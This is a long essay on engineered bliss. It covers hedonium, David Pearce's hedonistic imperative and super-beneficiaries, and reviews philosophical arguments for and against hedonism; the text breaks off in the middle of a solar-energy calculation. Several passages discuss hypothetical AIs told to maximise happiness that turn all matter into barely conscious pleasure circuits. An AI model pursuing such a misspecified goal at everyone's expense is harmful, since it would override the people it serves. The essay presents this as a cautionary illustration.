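# Engineered bliss as an ultimate aim: hedonium, the hedonistic imperative and their critics

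## Three proposals for engineering happiness, and the ideas behind them

Engineered bliss means using technology to produce pleasure far more intense or abundant than living creatures now feel. Some philosophers and futurists have proposed it as a goal for civilisation, and a few as the ultimate one. Discussions often treat three separate proposals as one. Hedonium is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy or computation. The hedonistic imperative is the British philosopher David Pearce's name for his programme of redesigning humans and other animals so that none of them ever feels worse than neutral. Super-beneficiaries are beings, probably digital ones, that would gain far more well-being than any human does from the same resources.

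These proposals would fill the future with very different minds. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) imagined an AI that valued only pleasure and asked how it would produce pleasure most efficiently. It would run digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience) in a state of euphoria and remove every faculty not needed for euphoria, perhaps including memory, perception and language. It might run only a coarse simulation of the brain's reward circuitry. It might also replace repeated calculations with a stored table of answers, or let many minds share most of the same machinery. The resulting minds would feel intense pleasure, if they felt anything, but would do nothing else.

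In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, the online manifesto that launched his programme, Pearce (1995) expects most of our descendants to lead active lives, in which they love, make things and pursue projects, but with much better moods. He complains that people will instead picture a laboratory rat pressing a lever to stimulate its own brain, a practice known as wireheading, and assume that is all he proposes. He would let people live that way if they chose. The Alignment Forum's *super beneficiaries* defines a super-beneficiary as a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources", which leaves open what kind of mind it has. Contributors there treat the term as a politer synonym for "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined creature that gains more from every sacrifice than those sacrificed lose.

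The proposals also differ in what they would mean for everyone already alive. Pearce's programme would make them and their descendants happier. Super-beneficiaries would live alongside us and compete with us. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss this prospect in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which considers digital minds with superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. A thoroughgoing hedonium project would have no use for existing beings except as raw material. In an interview with Raal (2025), in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, Pearce said that classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise pleasure minus pain, seems to require a "hedonium shockwave" that converts all matter and energy into bliss and destroys civilisation in the process. He presented this as one of the theory's counterintuitive implications, though not the most disturbing, and granted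 that every value system has some. But a civilisation could instead set aside some distant matter for hedonium and carry on as before.

### What pleasure is

Philosophers use the word "pleasure" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* lists ecstasy, relief, tranquillity and even Schadenfreude as pleasures, and boredom, grief and guilt as pains, along with toothache. An experience's hedonic tone, or valence, is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, whatever else it is like. Hedonic zero is the point where it is neither. Talk of "the most pleasure" assumes that all these experiences lie on one scale, which is contentious. Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, treats pleasure and pain as opposite sides of a single dimension of experience, but concedes that our intuitions conflict.

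Felt-quality accounts hold that all pleasant experiences share one distinctive feeling, and that an experience is a pleasure because it has that feeling. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, sets out two problems for this view. The first is the heterogeneity of pleasures. Sunbathing, solving a crossword and receiving an ovation are all pleasant, yet people who attend to what each is like struggle to find a feeling they share. The second is that pleasure and pain are opposites, and treating them as two more felt qualities does not explain why. Middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo are different sensations, but nobody would call them opposites.

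Heathwood's own answer belongs to the other main family of theories, on which a pleasure is a pleasure because of the attitude its subject takes towards it. He holds that a bodily sensation is pleasant if and only if the person having it wants to be having it for its own sake. The words "for its own sake" are needed because someone cleaning a wound with alcohol may want to feel the sting as a sign that the alcohol is working, even though it hurts. This account solves the heterogeneity problem, since people can want very different sensations. It also solves the puzzle about opposites, since wanting something and wanting it not to happen are opposites. Other philosophers in this family appeal to liking or enjoyment instead of desire.

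Defenders of felt quality mostly reply that pleasures do share a common ingredient, pleasantness itself, which we can recognise but not define. That reply isn't obviously wrong. There are also hybrid views, such as that of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who took pleasure to be a feeling that whoever has it at least implicitly apprehends as desirable.

This dispute affects what hedonium would have to contain. If pleasure is a felt quality, a mind stripped of memory and language might still have plenty of it. But if pleasure requires wanting, the mind must also be able to want its own sensations for their own sake. Sidgwick's definition is stricter still, since a creature that can't apprehend anything as desirable can't have pleasure in his sense. Some philosophers think every pleasure is about something. Euphoria can seem to have no object, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy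 suggests they could reply that it has a vague one, such as one's life or things in general. But it is hard to see how a bare reward circuit could be pleased about its life.

### Three claims that sound like one

"Hedonism" can refer to several positions, and a person can hold one without the next.

Hedonism about well-being is a claim about what makes a life go well for the one living it. It holds that pleasure is the only thing intrinsically good for a person and pain the only thing intrinsically bad, a view Buscicchi (2021) calls prudential hedonism in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*. Something is intrinsically good if it is good in itself, apart from anything it leads to. A hedonist can value friendship as highly as anyone, but must hold that it is good for the friends only because of the pleasure it contains or brings.

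Axiological hedonism is the wider claim that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself, for the world as well as for individuals. The moral philosopher W. D. Ross imagined two worlds with the same amounts of pleasure, pain, virtue and vice. In the first, the virtuous have the pleasure and the vicious have the pain, and in the second it is the reverse. A hedonist about well-being can agree that the vicious people in the second world have lives that are good for them and still think that world is worse, but an axiological hedonist has to call the two worlds equally good.

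Classical utilitarianism adds a duty to bring about the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain, counting everyone's equally. Someone could accept that only pleasure is good and still reject this duty, for example because she thinks she may put her own pleasure first, or that she mustn't kill one person to delight two others. She could also weigh pain more heavily than pleasure, as Pearce does. He is a negative utilitarian, one of a family of thinkers who give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness.

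The three proposals depend on these claims to very different degrees. Turning everything into hedonium as an ultimate aim requires all of them, plus the factual premise that stripped-down matter would yield the most pleasure. Pearce's central demand requires much less, since anyone who thinks suffering is bad and worth abolishing has a reason to consider it, whatever else they value. The question of what we would owe to super-beneficiaries arises on any theory of well-being that allows some being to have much more of it than we do.

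Hedonism about well-being has three main rivals. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Objective list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Perfectionists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she develops and exercises the capacities that make her the kind of being she is.

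Few rival theories of value deny that pleasure is good. Pummer (2017) points out that most philosophers who believe in several basic goods count pleasure among them, and disagree with hedonists about whether it is the only one. So a pluralist might welcome a little hedonium and object only to having nothing else. Hedonism is even harder to separate from desire theories. If Heathwood is right that pleasure is a matter of wanting, then one form of axiological hedonism is a version of the desire theory of value.

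### From Bentham's calculus to hedonium

People treated happiness as a quantity long before computers. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham, the English reformer who founded classical utilitarianism, listed what can make one pleasure worth more than another: intensity, duration, certainty, nearness, fecundity (its tendency to bring further pleasures) and purity. Only intensity and duration bear on the value of a pleasure in itself, since the others concern how likely or how useful it is.

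John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian of the next generation, thought this left out differences in quality. He held that the higher of two pleasures is the one that most people who know both prefer. Critics have long answered that "quality" either reduces to quantity or brings in some value other than pleasure. Hedonium follows Bentham's view. The faculties that Bostrom's AI discards are roughly the ones that Mill's higher pleasures would need.

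The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth came closest to the modern idea. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) defined the utilitarian goal as the greatest possible total of pleasure, summed over all time and all sentience. His proposed unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. Each unit counts the same whoever has it, so a quantity of happiness has three dimensions: intensity, time and the number of people. He thought time and number were easy to measure, with clocks and the census, but intensity was hard. In his passage on hedonimetry, he asked readers to imagine an ideal instrument, the hedonimeter, that would register a person's pleasure from moment to moment.

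Edgeworth took physics as his model. In the mechanics of his day, a system of bodies moves so that its energy, added up over time, is as great as possible. He suggested that souls might obey a similar law and be forever realising "the maximum energy of pleasure, the Divine love of the universe". In a review of the book, his fellow economist Jevons called Edgeworth's fearlessness in applying physics to pleasure "quite surprising". Edgeworth's idea was more an image than a proposal, since he was not planning to build anything, but he did draw a practical conclusion that has aged badly.

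Suppose, he wrote, that you have a fixed amount of fuel to share among engines of different efficiency, and you want the most energy. How much should the better engines get? He had already worked through the human version in 1877. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, reconstructs the model. Each sentient being $s$ receives an amount $y_s$ of stimulus, which depends on material resources, and gets pleasure

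$$\pi_s = k_s\,(f(y_s) - f(\beta_s)),$$

where $\beta_s$ is the threshold below which it feels no pleasure, $f$ is a curve that rises ever more slowly, and $k_s$ is the being's capacity for pleasure. To maximise the total, you keep moving resources to whoever would gain most from the next unit. Unless some beings convert resources so poorly that they end up with nothing, you stop when $k_s f'(y_s)$ is equal for all. Because the curve flattens, equal capacities call for equal shares. Unequal capacities call for unequal ones. If $f$ is a logarithm, a being with three times the capacity gets three times the resources and, given the same threshold, ends up with more than three times the pleasure.

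Edgeworth believed that capacities were unequal and followed the order of evolution. He wrote that "sound utilitarianism" had never meant a gorilla to count for one, and he extended this reasoning to human races, sexes and classes. Baccini argues that Edgeworth built the inequality into the mathematics from the start, rather than adding a prejudice to a neutral theory, and so made existing hierarchies look like scientific findings. Even if one rejects Edgeworth's beliefs about who had the greater capacity, the formula remains, and in it a super-beneficiary is a being with an enormous $k$.

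Edgeworth proposed only to redistribute resources among people, whereas Pearce's manifesto proposed to change people themselves. In Pearce's view, better circumstances can't make people happy for long because, after good or bad events, each of us tends to return to a usual level of mood, called the hedonic set point. Lottery winners and newlyweds, for example, return to theirs. Pearce would therefore use biotechnology to move the set point.

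The last step was to do without the organism. Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, started from what futurists call computronium, matter organised to compute as efficiently as possible. He called computronium optimised for the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and its counterpart for pain "dolorium". This changes Edgeworth's problem. With a fixed population, diminishing returns favour poor converters of resources, because good converters gain less and less as they receive more, and Edgeworth added a separate condition that everyone must get something. A builder of hedonium can always make another unit instead of giving more resources to an existing one, so diminishing returns no longer favour less efficient designs, and total pleasure is highest when the most efficient design gets everything.

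Contributors to LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, use "orgasmium" as another name for hedonium. The term usually comes up in discussions of an AI that is told to maximise happiness and fills the universe with blissful, barely conscious matter. Some contributors welcome the prospect, and others cite it as proof that happiness can't be all we value.

Writers use "utilitronium" in two senses, according to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, which credits Shulman with introducing the term "hedonium". Sometimes it is a synonym for hedonium, and sometimes it means matter arranged to produce whatever a particular utilitarian theory counts as good. In the wider sense, a utilitarian who values satisfied preferences would also want utilitronium, but it might contain no pleasure.

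## The case that pleasure is the only thing good in itself

Anyone who wants to fill the universe with pleasure, rather than satisfied preferences or something else, needs a reason to think pleasure is what matters. Nearly everyone agrees that pleasure is good, so the hard part is showing that nothing else is. Hedonists have tried to do this in four main ways.

### Knowing pleasure by feeling it

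The philosopher Sharon Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, argues that we observe the goodness of pleasure whenever we feel it. In her view, being intrinsically good just means having the positive felt quality that pleasures share. That makes hedonism true by definition, so she calls her position analytic hedonism. On this view, someone who had never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant might still pursue some things and avoid others, but would have no idea what it is for something to be worth pursuing for its own sake.

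Rawlette imagines a scientist listing every quality found in human experience. The scientist lists colours, sounds and smells easily, but can describe the two remaining qualities only as "good" and "bad". If Rawlette is right, a complete description of experience already includes some value, and David Hume's rule that you can't derive an "ought" from an "is" fails in this one case.

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore argued against definitions of this kind. A sensible person can ask whether pleasure is good, but not whether pleasure is pleasant, so "good" and "pleasant" can't mean the same. Rawlette replies that "good" has several senses. A pleasure can be bad all things considered, because of what it leads to, and that is enough to keep Moore's question open. She thinks nobody can coherently say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way. But a nihilist makes a milder claim,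 that pleasant feelings are intrinsically neutral like everything else. Rawlette would have to say that the nihilist is talking about some other feeling, and he doesn't seem to be.

Other critics argue that pain is bad because of our attitude to it. Christine Korsgaard wrote that "pain wouldn't hurt if you could just relax and enjoy it". Rawlette answers that pain has at least two separable parts, a bodily sensation and a feeling of badness. She points to some patients on morphine, or with certain brain lesions, who still feel the sensation but don't feel it as bad. She denies that these patients have merely lost an urge to avoid the sensation, since newborn babies can't plan to avoid anything and still seem to feel pain.

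Rawlette also cites Paul Brand, a doctor who spent years making gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who could no longer feel injuries to their hands and feet. The sensors' warning signals didn't stop the patients from harming themselves. A colleague told Brand that the signal would have to hurt, but when the team tried one that caused pain in a healthy part of the body, patients switched it off. Rawlette concludes that the brain needs a marker of harm that is both felt and motivating. This is good evidence that pain motivates people in a way that a mere signal doesn't. It is weaker evidence that pain would be bad apart from anyone's aversion to it, because Korsgaard could give the same account of Brand's patients.

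Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written against this family of arguments, grants that we know our own feelings with special directness but thinks this doesn't help. He counts every merely descriptive fact, even facts about consciousness, as part of the natural world. If goodness is something over and above that world, feeling pleasure acquaints us only with the feeling. Pleasure would feel exactly as it does now, and we would hold all the same beliefs about it, even if goodness belonged to eating bricks instead. If goodness is identical with some natural property, being closely acquainted with one such property still can't show that "good" refers to it. For that we need to study the concept and then see what in the world fits it.

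Rawlette can reply that her scientist found the feeling and its value together, and that Carlsmith has assumed they are separate, which she denies. But Rawlette and Carlsmith have both felt pleasure and still disagree about what they found, so it is hard to see how more introspection could settle it. Her claim that *only* pleasure is good is also fragile, because it depends entirely on her definition of "intrinsically good". Someone who thinks we feel the goodness of pleasure, but doesn't accept that this feeling is what "intrinsically good" means, can consistently believe in any number of other intrinsic goods.

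### Introspection against intuition

Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, begins by conceding that hedonism is counterintuitive. He then argues that moral intuitions are too unreliable for this to count against it. In condensed form:

1. People disagree widely about fundamental moral questions, and in every such disagreement at least one side is wrong. So moral error is widespread.
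2. Where error about a topic is widespread, we should keep only the beliefs that come from reliable processes.
3. Whatever process produces most moral beliefs must be unreliable, since it produced most of the errors.
4. Introspection of our own experience is reliable, and it produces the belief that pleasure is good.
5. We know of no other reliable source of moral belief.
6. So we should believe that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from that, and give up our other moral beliefs.

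Sinhababu uses the *Odyssey* to show how deep moral disagreement can be. Near the end, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu thinks such moral differences often lead to different factual beliefs rather than result from them. For example, people who already believe that men should rule women readily accept that women are less rational.

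Sinhababu says introspection is different. Someone looking at a lemon can attend to the experience and recognise its brightness, and someone feeling pleasure can recognise its goodness in the same way. In a shorter essay, *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he compares this with Galileo turning his telescope to the sky. The telescope had proved accurate about distant things on Earth, which was a reason to trust it about Jupiter's moons.

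In the comments on *New Guest Essays on Hedonism*, an EA Forum post that announced the essay, the user MichaelStJules objected that some people introspect and don't come to believe that pleasure is good. They include some moral antirealists, and also tranquilists, who hold that no experience can be better than one free of craving. Sinhababu's reply to cases like this is that other processes interfere. A person who feels guilty about sex, for example, may judge sexual pleasure to be bad because guilt obscures what introspection would show. That is plausible about guilt, but an antirealist needn't feel guilty. He may agree that an experience is pleasant without finding any moral fact in it.

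The analogy with brightness is weakest here, since the matters on which introspection has proved reliable are descriptive. Sinhababu recognises that introspection might reveal only that pleasure is good for the person who has it, and he tries to answer this problem with a theory of moral concepts. On this theory, a good state of affairs is one that hope and delight represent accurately. Such feelings represent things by resembling them, as when you share a friend's sadness and so know how she feels. Hope and delight are pleasant, so what they represent accurately is pleasure. He only sketches this theory and leaves its defence for another time, which is a serious omission because the theory is the central step of his argument.

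Even if that gap is filled, the argument doesn't quite establish hedonism. In the longer paper Sinhababu says we should doubt other goods rather than deny them. In the shorter one he concludes that pleasure is *probably* the only good thing, a much stronger claim. He also says there that if all we know about a belief is how often the process behind it produces truths, we should give the belief that probability. Suppose that moral intuition is right about proposed goods only one time in five, and that there are ten of them, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. If the cases are independent, the chance that all ten are worthless in themselves is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent. Something besides pleasure would then very likely be good, though we couldn't say what. The numbers are invented, and a hedonist could insist on much lower ones, but an unreliable process is still sometimes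 right. Someone who merely doubts that friendship is good in itself also has some reason not to replace all friendships with hedonium.

Sinhababu admits that another reliable source of moral belief might turn up, and asks for evidence that it is reliable. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer believe that reason is such a source.

### Would evolution spare pleasure?

A debunking argument casts doubt on a belief by explaining why people would hold it whether or not it was true. The philosopher Sharon Street has used evolution to debunk belief in objective moral truth generally. She argues that natural selection, which favours survival, shaped our values, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they matched the moral facts.

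De Lazari-Radek and Singer answered her in a 2014 book on Henry Sidgwick, and Crisp (2016) sets out their reply in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*. They concede that much of common-sense morality may be a product of selection with no claim to truth. But they argue that selection also gave us a general ability to reason, because reasoning helped our ancestors survive, and that we can use it to grasp truths that never helped anyone survive, including truths of higher mathematics. They think the principle of universal benevolence, on which everyone's good counts equally, is another such truth. They consider an intuition most reliable if it survives careful reflection, careful thinkers agree on it, and nobody can debunk it. Universal benevolence meets these conditions, they argue, since evolution would have led us to favour our own children over strangers.

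This undermines rivals to impartiality but not, by itself, rivals to pleasure. To undermine those, a hedonist needs a similar explanation of why we value achievement, knowledge and the rest. Roger Crisp offered one in *Reasons and the Good*, which Fletcher (2007) quotes and criticises in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution*. He suggested that hunter-gatherers who brought back more food would have received a bigger share and more status, so our respect for accomplishment may be left over from their social practices. Valuing honesty and authenticity would have helped people avoid deception. Crisp claimed only that this casts some doubt on the value of accomplishment.

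Fletcher objects that the same argument applies to pleasure. Early humans who enjoyed eating, mating and learning about their surroundings would have done more of these things and left more descendants. Individuals and societies that valued pleasure would have had an advantage too. So if an evolutionary origin casts doubt on the value of accomplishment, it seems to cast doubt on the value of pleasure as well.

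Hedonists can dismiss part of this evolutionary objection. Moen (2012) argues in *Because it feels good* that explaining why we *feel* pleasure is no threat, because pleasant feelings can have an evolutionary function and still be valuable. A toothache is still awful even if it was useful to our ancestors. But explaining why we *believe* that pleasure is good does threaten hedonism. Sinhababu replies that this belief is a by-product of introspection, which selection made accurate because creatures that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have formed bad beliefs about their surroundings and died.

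That would be a real difference between pleasure and accomplishment if introspection can detect value at all, which Carlsmith disputes. So the evolutionary debunking argument isn't independent support for hedonism. It may help rule out other intrinsic goods if Rawlette or Sinhababu is right about introspection, but if both are wrong, it counts equally against pleasure.

Crisp seems to have become less confident in debunking arguments. In his 2016 paper he says that if he learned he believes 7 + 5 = 12 only because his ancestors had to share out food, he would still be just as sure of it. He thinks a self-evident moral belief can survive such a discovery too, even the belief that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. A pluralist who finds it self-evident that knowledge is good could defend that belief in the same way.

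### Explaining the other goods

Hedonists can also argue from simplicity, without relying on introspection or evolution. *An Argument for Hedonism* (Moen, 2016) defends two premises: pleasure is intrinsically valuable and pain intrinsically disvaluable, and nothing else has intrinsic value or disvalue. To support the second, Moen argues that each of the other values pluralists propose is valuable as a means to pleasure or to avoiding pain. Friends, for example, are a source of comfort and fun, and people who value their friends for their own sake probably get more of both. If pleasure can account for the value of all these things, there is no need to treat them as valuable in themselves.

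Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism reconsidered*, blames hedonism's decline on two objections. One is that it is a philosophy fit for swine, and the other is Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give us any experiences we liked while we floated in a tank. Rawlette answers the first with the same kind of explanation as Moen. She accepts that a very happy pig may have a more intrinsically valuable life than a barely happy human, but adds that humans are more useful because they can solve problems that pigs can't. She likewise holds that a torturer's pleasure is as good in itself as the equally pleasant feeling of someone nursing an injured bird, but that a disposition to enjoy torture does so much harm that we rightly loathe it.

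These explanations are harder to defend when a critic stipulates that the useful effects are absent. Fletcher adapts Ross's two worlds to do this, giving the virtuous 110 units of well-being and the vicious 100 in one world, and the reverse in the other. Most of us prefer the first, though the totals are the same. A hedonist can reply that we learned to want the virtuous to do well in real life, where rewarding virtue encourages it, and that the preference persists when someone tells us to ignore the consequences. This may well be true, but a hedonist could give the same kind of reply to any counterexample.

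Pluralists can also use the method against hedonism. Pianalto (2009), in *Against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, argues that an evolutionary account of pleasure shows how closely pleasures depend on other goods, and that their value therefore can't be intrinsic. Many pleasures also seem to presuppose that something else matters. A father is delighted that his daughter has recovered because he thinks her recovery is important, and it would be odd to say that it is important because it delights him. Hedonism is still the simpler theory, but its simplicity counts in its favor only if it leaves out nothing that is good in itself.

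### What a hot bath and a proof have in common

So far the hedonist has assumed that pleasures share a quality we can identify by introspection. The heterogeneity problem is that some pleasures, such as taking a hot bath and finding a proof, seem to have no feeling in common. If they don't, it is unclear what Rawlette is acquainted with, or what anyone could maximise. Moen accepts that pleasures differ enormously and asks how they could still belong on one scale.

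Moen rejects Heathwood's solution, on which a sensation is pleasant because its subject wants to be having it. This seems to reverse the explanation, since we want pancakes because they taste good. If tasting good consisted in being wanted, he says, that explanation would be empty. Heathwood could answer that wanting a pancake now and wanting the taste while it is in your mouth are different desires, so one can explain the other. Moen's other objections are harder to answer. People can apparently feel a mild pleasure without wanting it to continue, and a pleasant surprise can arrive before they have had time to want anything.

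Moen also rejects a view he finds in Bentham, that a pleasant experience is two experiences, such as warmth and a separate feeling of pleasure that the warmth causes. When you jam a finger, you feel a pain in the finger, not a neutral sensation there and a separate drop in mood. And if you eat chocolate while pinching yourself, you can feel a mild pleasure and a mild pain at once, which is hard to explain if a single inner gauge records how you are doing.

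Moen's own answer, which he calls dimensionalism, builds on an analogy from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A symphony, falling rain and birdsong sound nothing alike, but each has a volume. Volume is a dimension along which sounds vary, not a kind of sound or an ingredient in one. Moen holds that pleasantness is a dimension of experiences in the same way, with pleasure on one side of zero and pain on the other. A bath and a proof can therefore be completely different experiences and still be about equally pleasant. This also explains how coffee can taste much the same to a child and an adult when only the adult enjoys it.

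If Moen is right, pleasure probably cannot exist on its own, just as loudness cannot exist without a sound. A designer of hedonium would have to give it some experience, however simple, that is pleasant.

Dimensionalism lets hedonists rank pleasures, but adding them up requires more than a ranking, just as a day at 20°C is warmer than a day at 10°C without being twice as warm. Rawlette cites research by Michel Cabanac and others, who found that people could rate bodily and mental pleasures and displeasures on a common scale, and that their later choices tended to produce the highest sum of those ratings. This suggests that one person can roughly add up her own pleasures, but it doesn't show how to add hers to someone else's. If pleasures turned out to have no common quality, Sinhababu would fall back on a hedonism with several kinds of goodness, one for each basic kind of pleasure, and "the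 most pleasure" might then have no definite meaning.

### From the only good to as much as possible

Suppose the hedonist has won every argument so far. She still can't conclude that we should produce as much pleasure as possible. For that she needs at least four more claims:

1. Anyone's pleasure gives everyone a reason to promote it.
2. Pleasures and pains in different lives add up to a total.
3. The pleasure of a newly created being adds to that total as much as the pleasure of someone who already exists.
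4. No duty outranks producing the greatest total.

Rawlette has three arguments for claim 1. First, pain seems, to the person in pain, like a reason for anyone nearby to help. Second, the feeling contains no reference to who should act. Third, there is probably no deep fact that makes me the same person as my future self, only a web of connected memories, beliefs and desires. It is therefore hard to see why I should have reason to care about my future pains and not yours. But an egoist can agree that your pleasure is as good as hers and still hold that she has a special reason to pursue her own. Sidgwick thought reason supported both egoism and impartial benevolence, and never found a way to choose between them.

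De Lazari-Radek and Singer hoped to settle the matter by debunking egoism as a product of evolved self-concern. Crisp replies that we would expect evolution to produce care for one's relatives, which is neither egoism nor impartial benevolence. If egoism is an extreme form of self-concern, then universal benevolence is an extreme form of concern for others, and the debunking argument gives no reason to reject only one of them. Rawlette's argument about personal identity looks more promising, provided one accepts her view of the self.

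Claim 2 requires comparisons between people as well as within one life, and a rate of exchange between pleasure and pain. Crisp points out that it would be absurd to aim only at maximising pleasure, because that would ignore pain, so even a hedonist has two aims to balance.

On claim 3, Rachels argues in *Hedonic value* (1998) that even the pleasure of potential persons matters. This fits axiological hedonism well, since if pleasure makes the world better, it should do so whoever has it. But someone who is a hedonist only about well-being can hold that pleasure is good *for* those who exist and see nothing regrettable about an empty planet.

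Sinhababu supports claim 4 by analysing moral concepts. He considers it a conceptual truth that an action is better in one respect if it helps bring about a better state of affairs. He grants that duties such as a duty not to kill could still outrank good consequences. But he thinks we should give up belief in those duties because it comes from unreliable intuition, so the case for maximising again depends on his sceptical argument.

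Someone who accepts all four claims need not calculate the consequences of every action. Rawlette thinks that people who want the most happiness should normally keep promises and refuse to kill the innocent, because they predict consequences badly and need to be able to rely on one another. She allows an exception when it is almost certain that taking one innocent life will save 10,000 others. Her rule against killing therefore depends on how well the agent can predict and how much is at stake. An agent with better foresight and a plan to fill whole galaxies with bliss would have much less reason to follow the rule.

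## Hedonium: arranging matter to produce the most pleasure

Nobody needs to be fond of bare reward circuits to end up with hedonium. It is enough to be a classical utilitarian, look far ahead, and ask which arrangement of matter would yield the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. We ought to bring about the greatest possible sum of pleasure minus pain.
2. A pleasure counts the same wherever and whenever it occurs, even in a mind that would not otherwise have existed.
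3. Pleasures add up without limit, so twice as much matter in the same blissful state is twice as good.
4. Computing hardware can support minds that feel pleasure.
5. Feeling pleasure takes only part of a mind.
6. The most efficient design would contain that part and little else.
7. So we ought, when we can, to turn all the matter and energy within reach into that design.

Step 1 is the obvious one to dispute. Pluralists and desire theorists think pleasure isn't the only thing worth promoting, negative utilitarians think pain matters more than pleasure, and believers in rights think there are things we mustn't do even to produce the most pleasure.

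Step 2 rules out discounting the future. An economist who discounts at 1 per cent a year would value a pleasure 10,000 years away at less than one part in $10^{43}$ of the same pleasure today, so a distant galaxy of bliss would be worth almost nothing. Utilitarians generally refuse to discount, because a toothache hurts just as much if it happens later. Giving full weight to minds that would not otherwise exist is harder to defend. Some utilitarians hold that our obligations are mainly to people who exist already or will exist anyway. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates the loss from sudden extinction on that view, assuming nobody then alive could expect to see space colonised. Each of the roughly six billion people then living would lose about 40 years of life. He puts this loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. It would be terrible, but it gives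 nobody a reason to fill galaxies with new minds.

Some people who accept all this still deny that pleasures add up without limit. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* uses total utilitarianism as its example of an unbounded view, on which enough happy people could produce any quantity of value. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the effective altruism movement, has become troubled by where such views lead. According to Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, maximising total well-being means copying whichever digital mind scores best as many times as possible. MacAskill's alternative, "saturationism", holds that welfare stops adding value once enough similar lives exist. Hedonium would presumably reach that point early, because it is all alike.

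Pearce rejects step 4. He told Raal that ordinary digital computers can't bind their processing into a single subject of experience, however fast or complicated they become. But a hedonist who agrees with him only has to choose a different material. *Hedonic Utilitarianism* (2024), an essay against the theory, makes the same argument with mouse brains in jars.

Step 5 depends on what pleasure is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pleasant sensations from being pleased that something is the case, for example that the shop is open. If a sensation's pleasantness depends on being pleased about it, as some attitude-based theories hold, a designer has to keep whatever lets a mind be pleased about its own sensations, which could be a large part of the mind.

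Finally, someone might grant that a bare circuit can feel pleasure and still doubt step 6, because richer minds might feel enough extra pleasure to justify the extra resources they use. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* raises the worry that they wouldn't. Its author, trying to see the appeal of a universe full of simulated happy lives, pictures people who meet each other, learn skills and make art. But maximising pleasure is a different aim from maximising happy lives, and once we can build very different kinds of mind, the two aims could produce very different futures. Friendship and art take computation, and a pleasure maximiser would include them only if nothing that used less computation felt as good.

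### Pleasure per joule

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman treats all this as a question of efficiency. He suggests that a hedonistic utilitarian could approximate the net pleasure in a colonised galaxy as

$$E_h H - E_d D,$$

where $E_h$ and $E_d$ are the expected amounts of energy going into hedonium and dolorium, $H$ is the pleasure hedonium yields per joule, and $D$ is the pain dolorium yields per joule. (His default guess is that $H$ and $D$ are equal, which others dispute.) Humans and animals don't appear in the formula. Neither do computers built for other purposes. If the colonists put even a modest share of their resources into hedonium or dolorium, Shulman thinks everything else would be negligible by comparison.

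There are two reasons to expect $H$ to be large. First, a brain spends much of its energy on seeing, moving and remembering, and hedonium would not. Second, hedonium's pleasure could be more intense. In animals, pleasure evolved as part of a control system for reproduction. Shulman suggests that an orgasm may be weaker than the pain of a deadly injury because an animal gains much less reproductive success from one mating than it loses by dying. A designer who wanted only pleasure could keep it constantly at its maximum intensity.

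Writers don't quite agree on what to maximise. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defines hedonium by the pleasure it yields per kilogram and second, while Shulman uses pleasure per unit of energy. These measures could favour different machines, since a circuit that used energy quickly might produce a lot of pleasure per kilogram and second but little per joule. Over the lifetime of a galaxy, usable energy is probably the scarcer resource, so Shulman's measure seems better for this argument.

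The short cuts that Bostrom's AI takes in *Superintelligence* are all ways of raising the yield. Each relies on a different assumption about what pleasure requires:

- Leaving out faculties, including executive function (the ability to plan and control one's own behaviour), works if pleasure doesn't need a subject who can notice or think about it.
- Simulating coarsely, without the processes inside each neuron, works if that fine detail adds nothing to the feeling.
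- Using lookup tables saves work, but a machine that does nothing except play back stored answers looks more like a film of a mind than a mind.
- Sharing hardware between minds is a real gain only if there are still many pleasures afterwards and not one.

The AI uses only shortcuts that preserve pleasure *according to its own definition*, so any mistake in the definition affects everything it builds. A page of quotations, also called *Hedonium*, reproduces this passage but stops just before Bostrom adds, "It is unclear how desirable this would be." He then warns that an AI with the wrong criterion could fill the universe with processes that are "unconscious and completely worthless". Bostrom is illustrating how hard it is to give a machine even an apparently simple goal, not recommending the result.

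### What one star could run

The Sun radiates about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts, and a human brain runs on about 20. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

$$\frac{3.8 \times 10^{26}\ \text{W}}{20\ \text{W}} = 1.9 \times 10^{25}\ \text{brains}.$$

About 8.3 billion people are alive today, so the Sun could power roughly 2.3 million billion brains for each of them. The calculation assumes that:

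- a Dyson sphere, a set of solar collectors surrounding the star, catches all of its light;
- no energy goes into building the system, cooling it or repairing it, and none is lost on the way to the brains;
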